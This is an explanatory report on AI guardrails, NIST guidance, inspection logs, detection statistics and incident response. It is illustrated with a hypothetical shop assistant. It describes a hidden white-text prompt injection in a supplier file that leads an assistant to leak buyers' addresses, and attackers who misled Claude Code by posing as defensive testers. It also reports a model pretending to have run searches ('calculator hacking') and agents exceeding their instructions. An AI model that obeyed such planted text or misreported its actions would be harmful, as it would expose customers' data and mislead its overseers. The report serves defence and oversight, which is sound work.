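The most direct link between guardrails and the four functions comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist in NIST's Computer Security Division. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, divides guardrails into six types and connects each to a sequence of functions:

| Type of guardrail | Functions | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Map → Manage | Removing personal data, detecting adversarial prompts |
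| Policy and governance | Govern → Map → Manage | Limits on scope, access rights based on a person's role |
| Model-level | Map → Measure → Manage | Alignment training, safety classifiers |
| Output | Measure → Manage | Redaction, detecting invented facts |
| Action and execution | Govern → Manage | Approval workflows, software that checks actions against written rules |
| Monitoring, auditing and logging | Measure → Manage | Detecting anomalies, audit trails |

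A single checkpoint can belong to several of these types. If the shop's gateway checks prompts for jailbreaks, masks addresses in responses, holds large refunds for approval and logs every verdict, it acts as an input, output, action and logging guardrail. If it uses a safety classifier, it arguably also includes a model-level guardrail.

Vassilev doesn't explain the arrows or link them to subcategories. For inputs, he may mean that an organisation decides what its assistant is for under Map, then enforces that limit under Manage. The shop would record that the assistant handles orders and returns, and block requests for medical advice.

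It is less clear why output guardrails involve Measure while input guardrails do not, since a guard model scores prompts and responses in much the same way. In the framework, Measure mostly means assessing a system's risks and trustworthiness, so a score for one message would hardly count as Measure in either case. A false positive rate calculated from thousands of labelled messages would count, whether they were prompts or responses.

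The mapping is a useful way to sort controls, but it is not official guidance. Vassilev introduces it with "one may think of" in a research paper, and devotes the rest of the paper to a proof that no set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### Related documents and their status

Several other NIST projects could give more detailed guidance on input and output checks. Most were unfinished when NIST last reported on them.

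*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), also known as IR 8596, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025, scheduled a workshop on it for 14 January 2026, and took comments until 30 January. The comments were to inform the next version, an initial public draft.

Megas and colleagues organise the profile around three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Inline inspection belongs to at least two of them, because a guard model that looks for prompt injections helps secure the shop's assistant and is also a use of AI for defence. The shop then has to secure the guard model as well. The team intends its recommendations to be technology-neutral, so the finished profile probably won't specify which detector to use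 or where to put it.

The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) could be more specific. An overlay takes controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and adapts them to a particular type of system. The catalogue already has a control for validating input, SI-10, and another for filtering output, SI-15. NIST wrote both for software in general, where validating input might mean checking that a date has the right format. (The "SI" in these numbers stands for System and Information Integrity, not Super Intelligence.)

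An overlay for generative AI could spell out what those controls mean for a chatbot, where almost any sentence is valid input. NIST planned overlays for generative AI and agents but had not scheduled the generative AI one as of early 2026, according to AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1* (2026), an unofficial summary. In January, NIST published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI. That overlay is unlikely to help much with prompts, because predictive systems such as fraud detectors mostly process structured data.

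The critical-infrastructure profile was at an even earlier stage. NIST's concept note describes a planned document whose guidance the agency has not settled. An operator of a power grid or water system cannot yet use it to decide how to check an assistant's inputs and outputs.

NIST's newest document in this area is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from 9 November 2026 numbered Special Publication 2400-102. It defines terms for attacks on machine-learning systems and classifies the attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) announced that this edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

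The draft describes ways to reduce the damage from attacks, but NIST means it to inform later standards and practice guides, so it serves mainly as a shared vocabulary. That vocabulary could still improve inspection records. Vassilev, for example, uses the 2025 edition's identifier NISTAML.018 for the class of attacks called misuse violations. If two companies label their verdicts with such identifiers, they can compare the attacks they see even if their detectors use different category names.

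The new abstract uses "SI systems" where the previous edition (NIST, 2025) used "AI systems", so someone searching for NIST's current guidance needs to try both terms.

NIST also names an update to its incident response guidelines, SP 800-61, as future work.

### The revision of the AI RMF

In July 2026, a year after the White House called for changes to the AI RMF, the online copy of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) still had the text of version 1.0, under a notice that a revised version was in progress.

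Under NIST's numbering policy, the next version should be 1.1 if the revision is minor and 2.0 if it is major. NIST expects to complete a formal review with the AI community by 2028.

The changes the White House requested give NIST no reason to add or remove anything about inspection. But subcategory numbers could change, so an organisation that labels its controls "MEASURE 2.4" should also record which version of the framework it used.

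### The claim that inspection is foundational

NIST does not claim in the AI RMF or the generative AI profile that inspection is foundational to AI governance, in the sense that the rest of a company's risk management depends on it. Companies that sell AI governance and security products come closer to making that claim.

Airia, one such company, published an article about the NIST report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. Airia described it as "settled" that monitoring after deployment will become central to AI governance, but acknowledged that the report was an analysis of gaps, not a mandate. The article ends by inviting readers to schedule a walkthrough with Airia's team.

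Airia's statement is about monitoring in general, which a business can do without inline inspection. Even if monitoring becomes central, that doesn't mean every organisation needs a checkpoint that can block messages.

NIST has always described the AI RMF as voluntary. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, overstates the framework's standing by calling alignment with it "effectively mandatory" for federal contractors and agencies under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A contract or another law could still require a particular company to follow the framework.

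Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, which is a good reason to check them against NIST's own text. The claims may still be right, and two web pages can't establish that vendors invented the idea. People with nothing to sell may also consider inspection essential.

NIST's documents offer some support for inspection. NIST wants risk management to be continuous, and MEASURE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1 both call for monitoring systems in use. The generative AI profile specifically recommends content filters. In June 2026, NIST (2026) also presented Vassilev's proof as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security. An organisation has to learn about new attacks before it can update its guardrails against them, and it can do so through inspection, red-teaming or reports from other companies.

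Vassilev gives inspection an even larger role. He defines alignment as a state in which the system processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and security as the ability to withstand attempts to force it out of that state. Under those definitions, security depends largely on sorting prompts correctly. The AI RMF's concept of security is broader and also includes responding to attacks and recovering from them.

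The framework treats Govern and Map, rather than inspection, as foundational. NIST describes Govern as a function that runs through the other three, and calls the outcomes of Map "the basis for" Measure and Manage. This order makes practical sense for inspection. The shop's checkpoint can't flag a promise of a $600 refund as a violation until somebody has set the limit at $500, and nobody will act on its alerts unless somebody has that job.

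Inspecting prompts and responses also can't be foundational to the framework, because the framework covers many systems that have no prompts. For example, inspection wouldn't help with a loan-scoring model that treats two groups of applicants unfairly. The claim that inspection is foundational is more plausible for chatbots and agents, because much of what can go wrong with them passes through text. Even for these systems, NIST's text supports at most that an organisation should monitor its system in use and consider filtering its inputs and outputs.

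## What inspection contributes to risk assessment

Inspection records can improve a risk assessment, even if inspection is not foundational to AI governance. NIST defines risk in terms of likelihood and harm. Tests before release are poor evidence of likelihood because nobody yet knows what people will ask the system. A checkpoint inspects what people actually ask, so its records should lead to a better estimate of likelihood.

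NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that developers often don't know how others will use their systems. NIST lists evidence for estimating the likelihood and magnitude of impacts in subcategory MAP 5.1 of the AI RMF: expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, outside feedback and "other data". Inspection records fit that list, but NIST doesn't name them.

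The records are much less informative about harm. A log can show that an employee pasted 4,000 customer records into a chatbot, but the damage depends on who later gets hold of them. The shop would have to estimate the damage from other evidence, such as the cost of earlier data breaches.

### Forecasts before release

Developers can sometimes forecast how a model will behave in real use before they release it, but the best forecasts depend on records of earlier use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

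The team compared these forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for the usual tests, which is close to chance. However, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Even that assumption requires a developer to have measured the previous model in use.

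A company without its own records can start with public ones. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data. The shop could use public records for its first assistant and switch to its own later.

Some forecasts were badly wrong. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live service, so developers still need to measure behaviour after release.

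### Other ways to learn about use

Surveys can cover things that inspection can't, such as what employees do on their own phones. But employees may not admit to breaking a rule, and few could say how often they paste customer data into a chatbot. A participant in a NIST workshop, quoted by Rao and colleagues, warned that people tend to ignore automated pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

User reports take little effort to collect but cover only what users notice and object to. A customer who tricks the shop's assistant into a larger refund won't report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the measured rate of violating content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

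Red-teaming is better than inspection for finding out what could go wrong and how badly, but it doesn't show how often failures happen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an earlier GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 27% of a set of difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the model's failure rate in ordinary use would have been far lower than 73%.

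The strongest alternative is to have people read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no detector flagged. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often violations occur and doesn't need a detector or a checkpoint that can block messages. The main drawback is that people have to read thousands of messages to find a few rare violations.

Risk assessment alone is a weak reason to install inline inspection, but an organisation that already inspects its traffic gets useful data at little extra cost. Blocking can distort that data. If someone rewords a blocked request five times and is blocked each time, the log contains six flags from one person with one aim.

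### What the records reveal

An inspection record usually includes the message's destination, so an employer can list the AI services its staff use. It might find four chatbots in its records but only one in the inventory of AI systems it keeps under GOVERN 1.6. It could also count how often each department sends card numbers, customer addresses or source code to each service. This information would help it decide whether to buy a business account, train one team or block a site.

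For each kind of violation, the shop needs both a count and a rate, and the rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.

Records can also show what changes after a model update. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. But such comparisons can mislead, because users and system prompts change too. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models.

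If the shop's violations rose by 20% in the week after a model update, the new model might not be the cause. The shop could check by running the same saved prompts through the old and new models. It should also avoid changing its detector at the same time.

### From flags to the true rate

The share of messages that a detector flags is not the share that violate the policy, because the detector misses some violations and flags some harmless messages. If q is the share flagged, π the true rate, r the recall and s the specificity, then

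q = r·π + (1 − s)·(1 − π)

The first term is the violations that the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Suppose a provider receives a million prompts a day and its detector flags 0.8% of them. With a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99.5%, the true rate is (0.008 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.32%. The provider may have measured the specificity slightly wrong, however, and the estimate is very sensitive to such errors:

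| Real specificity | Estimated true rate | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.32% | 3,200 |
| 99.4% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 99.3% | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| 99.2% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.1% | −0.11% | Impossible |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in specificity cuts the estimate by two-thirds. A negative estimate means that at least one input is wrong. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 95% to 75% would raise the estimate only from 0.32% to 0.40%.

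The correction matters less when violations are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier had a recall of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, both worse than in the example above. Even so, the correction only raised the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed flaws and the false alarms almost cancelled out.

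For rare events, one option is to narrow the search before applying the formula. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. Only about one report in a thousand described such harm, so a small error in specificity would have made the corrected count meaningless. The study therefore applied the formula only to reports picked out by an initial search, about 78% of which were real cases. This makes the result far more stable, but it leaves out any cases the initial search missed.

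*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator, r + s − 1, is small. If recall and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by five points.

A detector's failure to flag anything does not prove that a system is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked other agents' conversations and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. In one set of conversations, it flagged no defects. The paper concludes that such a result can't put any limit on the true defect rate without human labels, because the detector may be unable to detect the defects that are present.

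### How many messages people must label

If the provider wants the corrected rate to be within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence, it has to measure specificity about as precisely. That takes roughly 21,000 labelled harmless messages. With only 1,000, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8%. About 100 labelled violations are enough to measure recall, but they must include some that the detector missed, so the provider can't take them all from flagged messages.

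Counting violations in a random sample is easier than applying the correction. Dobi and colleagues estimate the required sample size as n ≈ 1.96²·π/h², where π is the violation rate and h is the acceptable error. For a rate of 0.32% and an error of 0.1 percentage points, n is about 12,000. The correction therefore makes sense mainly if the provider can reuse one measurement of specificity for many weeks, which is safe only while the detector and the traffic stay much the same.

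Flags are more useful for choosing which messages people should read. The provider could label 1,000 of its 8,000 daily flagged messages. If about 380 are real violations, flagged violations make up about 0.30% of all traffic. The provider could then label 3,000 unflagged messages. If none is a violation, the rate among unflagged messages is probably below 0.1%, and the overall rate is between about 0.28% and 0.43%. At three minutes per message, labeling these 4,000 messages takes 200 hours, compared with 600 hours for the random sample of 12,000.

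Pinterest uses a similar approach every day. It is more likely to sample posts that many people saw or that a safety model scores as risky, and it then adjusts the result for the uneven sampling. A language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of purely human review. That model makes mistakes too, so Pinterest compares its labels with those of human experts. As a rule of thumb, it corrects for these mistakes once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

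### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or making most of a user's personal decisions. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. This was out-of-band monitoring, because the conversations had already taken place.

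To protect privacy, the team used an Anthropic tool called Clio. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest and described the relevant behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting users at length. The researchers didn't view any user's data without permission. Microsoft uses other safeguards for research on its Copilot chatbot. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), filters remove details such as phone numbers before researchers receive the data, and each published figure covers more than 200 users.

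The most common severe problem was the potential to seriously distort a user's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. Moderate or severe problems of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. A risk assessment could use that difference, since a dating coach and a coding assistant built on the same model would have very different risks.

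The narrow interval reflects only the sample size, not classification errors. The larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is not precise enough to establish a rate this low. A false positive rate of 0.05% would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the results as highly precise estimates.

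The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The rate of problems rose, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The team couldn't attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings. Users gave the problematic conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so Anthropic would have missed much of the problem if it had relied on complaints.

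### NIST's report on monitoring

In AI 800-4, the March 2026 NIST monitoring report that Airia wrote about, Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column below is an inference about where inspection would help.

| Category | What it measures | What inspection records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Changes in the rate of bad responses |
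| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Delays and failed checks |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for users | What people ask for, but often not why |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Detected jailbreaks and prompt injections |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Counts of known policy violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Very little |

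The team built these categories from published research and three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. The team began with 23 papers and ended with 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme.

The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is, because the workshops were not a representative sample. The quotations come from notes, not recordings. The literature review stopped at June 2025, so it doesn't include newer methods such as the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

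Many of the gaps would affect an inspection programme. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring and good labelled data to check results against, and some were unsure what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Attendees said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service, and that others make too little use of the data they already collect. An inspection system could help detect violations, but it would add to the unused data if nobody analysed its records. NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-4, invites comments on how the agency can best support monitoring.

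### What the records miss

Inspection records leave out every channel that the checkpoint doesn't cover. One workshop attendee described the difficulty of not knowing which systems people use on personal devices. These gaps can make a policy look more successful than it is. If an organization blocks a popular chatbot and its staff switch to using it on their phones, recorded violations will fall while the actual number stays the same. Even OpenAI's large study left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file.

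Some harm happens after the conversation ends. A user who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a probable lower limit. The shop might discover a fraudulent refund only when an accountant checks the month's returns. Harm can also build up over several conversations that each look ordinary. OpenAI calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term challenge. The shop could learn more by comparing its inspection records with complaints, refunds and security reports.

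Detectors also can't count cases in a category that nobody has defined. OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. Workshop attendees mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. An organisation that has a detector for swear words but none for bad financial advice may conclude that swearing is its bigger problem.

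An open-ended search can find some of these missing categories. Williams and colleagues had a model search simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and showed that this would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and rarer failures are harder to find this way. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so an organisation has to look for it in other ways, such as red-teaming.

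## Logs, incident response and privacy

After an incident, responders have to work out what happened, whom it affected and how to stop it. They need the details of particular conversations, not just the totals used in a risk assessment. The model does not retain earlier conversations, so responders depend on what the checkpoint and other systems recorded.

### What a useful record contains

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists 12 fields worth logging. The table below includes many of them and adds others that describe the inspection.

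| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 June, 14:03:22 UTC | Put events from several systems in order |
| Session number | 551902 | Find the rest of the conversation, and match it with other logs |
| User | Customer account 20417 | Find what else the same person did |
| Agent | Support assistant, live version | Separate the assistant's actions from an employee's |
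| Model version | The provider's name for it, with the date | Check whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Policy and detector version | Policy 14, threshold 0.8 | Know which rules applied at the time |
| Prompt and response | Full text, or text with names masked | Read what the customer asked and what the assistant disclosed |
| Retrieved sources | Tablet warranty guide, version 3 | Find where a hidden instruction came from |
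| Tool calls and results | Looked up orders 88120 to 88124 | List the customer records that the assistant read |
| Verdict and score | Personal data, 0.62 | See how close the checkpoint came to acting |
| Action | Allowed | Tell whether the customer received the response |

Logged times are useful only if the systems' clocks agree. If the gateway's clock runs three minutes fast, a refund could appear to come before the message that caused it. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, therefore requires federal agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source.

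The user and the agent need separate fields because the agent acts on the user's behalf. A database typically logs every lookup under the agent's own account, so only the inspection record or the application's log connects a lookup to the user who was chatting.

Recording only the name of a retrieved file isn't enough, because an attacker could replace a poisoned file with a clean one the next day. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, would reveal the swap, but only a saved copy would preserve the poisoned file's hidden text. The model's response also needs to be saved, because responders can't recreate it by repeating the prompt. CoSAI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice.

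The guard model's verdict is the least reliable field in a log entry. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in August 2026. When agencies use AI to analyse logs, CISA wants them to treat the AI's output as derived data and keep the link to the original record, so that somebody can review or challenge the result. The same reasoning applies to guard models, because an investigator cannot tell whether a verdict was right if the log entry contains only "jailbreak, 0.93".

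CISA also warns that an organisation can collect logs it can't use, because the data arrives late, lacks key details or consists only of summaries. Inspection logs can also fail to record when a check didn't run, so an hour when the inspector was down looks the same as an hour without violations.

An intruder or an agent with too much access might also edit the log. OMB expects agencies at the advanced level of its logging maturity scale to encrypt their logs and hash them regularly. Regular hashing makes later changes detectable.

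### A poisoned warranty guide

Suppose the shop lets suppliers upload product guides to the files that its assistant searches. On 1 June, somebody with a stolen supplier password uploads a new warranty guide for a tablet. The last page has instructions in white text for any AI system that reads it to look up recent orders for that tablet and include the buyers' names and addresses in its answer. The developers never limited the order tool to the signed-in customer's orders. On 12 June, a customer complains that she asked about her warranty and received five strangers' addresses.

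The shop learns of the incident from the customer's complaint, whether or not it keeps inspection records. If it does, a responder can find the customer's conversation by its session number and see within minutes that the assistant retrieved the guide and then looked up five orders. The log also contains three earlier responses that the checkpoint blocked for containing addresses, the first on 3 June. If someone had reviewed that first alert, the shop would have found the problem nine days sooner. Without records, the responder has only the customer's screenshot. The responder can ask the assistant the same question, but it may not follow the hidden instruction this time, and the responder could easily conclude that the model had made the addresses up.

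The next task is scoping, or finding out how far the incident extends. The shop received about 12,000 prompts in those 12 days. A search for the guide finds 64 conversations in which the assistant retrieved it. In 41 of them, the assistant then looked up other people's orders. The checkpoint blocked three of those responses, so 38 reached users. Of these, 29 went to one account, presumably the attacker's, and nine went to ordinary customers. The tool results for the 38 conversations contain the details of 173 buyers.

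Without inspection records, the shop might still have the database's log. It would list the 5,000 orders the assistant looked up during the period, nearly all for legitimate reasons, but wouldn't show which conversation each lookup came from, so the shop would have to treat about 4,600 customers as possible victims.

Responders also need to look beyond the first problem they find. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets. The shop takes the hidden sentence from the record, searches all its files for the same words, and finds a second poisoned guide, for a laptop, that the assistant hasn't used yet.

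The shop can now contain the incident by removing two files and suspending the supplier's login and one customer account, while leaving the assistant running. Without the records, it wouldn't know that a file was responsible, let alone which one, so the safe choice would be to switch off the order tool or the whole assistant. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, because some containment steps, such as purging conversation histories, destroy evidence.

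For recovery, the developers limit the order tool to the signed-in customer's own orders. To check that the limit works, they then replay the 41 saved prompts on an isolated copy of the system that still contains the poisoned guide. Without saved prompts, they would have to write their own tests, which might not resemble the real conversations.

Finally, the shop has to report the breach. If some of the buyers live in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives it 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify a regulator and, where possible, state roughly how many people were affected. The records let the shop write to 173 people and tell each of them what it disclosed. Otherwise, it would have to alarm 4,600 people, most of them unaffected, or delay the letters while it investigated.

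In this example, blocking stopped only three of the 41 disclosures, and the records were far more useful. Out-of-band monitoring or thorough application logs could have supplied the same evidence. The limit on the order tool would have prevented all the disclosures without inspecting any text.

### What NIST's incident guidance says

NIST Special Publication 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson and colleagues) is the current edition of NIST's incident response guidance. It replaced a 2012 edition that gave detailed procedures for handling incidents. NIST dropped those procedures because they change too often and vary too much between technologies for a single static document. The new edition attaches recommendations to the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework and gives each outcome a high, medium or low priority for incident response.

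Nelson and colleagues give medium priority to generating logs, which they call vital to detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents. They give high priority to establishing the sequence of events and the root cause, and to collecting incident data in a way that preserves its integrity and origin. Responders don't always need to follow formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. But all the incident data they collect counts as evidence, and the organisation should consider possible prosecution when deciding how long to keep it.

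These recommendations apply to the shop's assistant, but they don't list prompts, retrieved documents or model versions as things to log. CoSAI's framework is more useful for that, and it follows the structure of the NIST guide.

The guide also covers only cybersecurity incidents, which it defines as events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that break laws or security policies. This definition clearly includes the poisoned warranty guide, but it might not include a chatbot that encourages a user's delusion if there is no attacker and no data leaks.

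NIST's November report on its May 2026 workshop, Internal Report 8621, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST says the workshop had more than 400 participants. The agency's key areas for future work include the planned update of SP 800-61 and possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It lists monitoring and evidence collection among the additional activities. Participants therefore helped NIST identify evidence as a subject that needs work, but the agency has not yet said what an organisation should record about a prompt.

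The workshop slides give some idea of what the update might contain. NIST planned one workstream to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and another to develop recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) distinguished incidents in which AI is the target from those in which an attacker or defender uses it as a tool. He also asked which real incidents would justify new guidance, so the update's content was still undecided in May.

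Organisations may not be ready for either kind. Robert Saul, who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, wrote in his workshop abstract, published by NIST (2026), that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans. He called the four-phase life cycle in SP 800-61 proven. Revision 3 had replaced that 2012 model a year earlier, although NIST still lets organisations use whichever model suits them.

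### When the agent is the source of the incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for developers training and evaluating highly capable agents. The agencies note that these may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. One recommendation, to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, resembles inline inspection.

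The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that follows a prompt injection doesn't meet this definition, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. The shop's breach was therefore a cybersecurity incident and not primarily a control incident. Without the retrieved text, the shop couldn't tell which kind of incident it had, because the tool calls alone would show an assistant reading other customers' orders for no apparent reason.

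The agencies also define near-misses as events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that collecting near-miss reports could show which controls repeatedly come close to failing. Blocked messages could be a source of near-misses, but the organisation would have to pick out the few in which its own agent tried to exceed its task, because most are false alarms or failed attacks by users.

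According to Hoefer's summary, the agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and keep tamper-resistant logs. They also expect developers to find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

### How providers trace misuse

Model providers have records from all their customers, so they can find patterns that no single customer could. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. OpenAI found that the Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked, according to the news site The Record in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). It also found that the Iranian operators used seven invented journalists, and that about a dozen outlets published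 or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

Each request to write an article probably looked harmless on its own. The pattern becomes clearer when an investigator links several accounts to the same false identities and finds the articles online. OpenAI could tell from its usage data what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, but measuring the campaigns' reach also required evidence from outside the company.

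*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an investigation that began with suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that a small number of the attacks succeeded. The operators split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. In the ten days after the investigation began, Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

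Both cases show that usage records can support an investigation after individual requests get past the safeguards. They don't show how often this works, because providers can report only the campaigns they find. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check the conversations. The provider may discover an attack on the shop's account before the shop does, so the shop needs session numbers it can match with the provider's and a contact who will answer when the provider calls.

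### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now set a deadline for companies to report an AI incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the American state laws. The European entries below come from the laws themselves.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
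| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for the widest disruption |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for the personal data | Personal data breaches | 72 hours |

The two state laws apply to the company that develops the shop's model, not to the shop. The shop is more likely to face deadlines under data protection laws and its own contracts. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws, and that health care, finance and critical infrastructure have additional rules.

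The EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A shop's support assistant normally wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company should confirm which date applies to its system. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents without undue delay.

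Federal incident reporting in the United States is less settled. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The force then put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

Deadlines like these usually run from when an organisation learns of an incident, so they don't speed up detection. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model that the company was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A 72-hour limit that started on discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and the report.

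Good records can shorten both parts, since someone can search them for trouble before anyone complains and then quickly establish the facts a regulator will ask for. But an organisation that doesn't look at its logs may find during an investigation that it had evidence of the problem for weeks. The shop would have to explain why nobody acted on the alert of 3 June.

### The cost of keeping prompts

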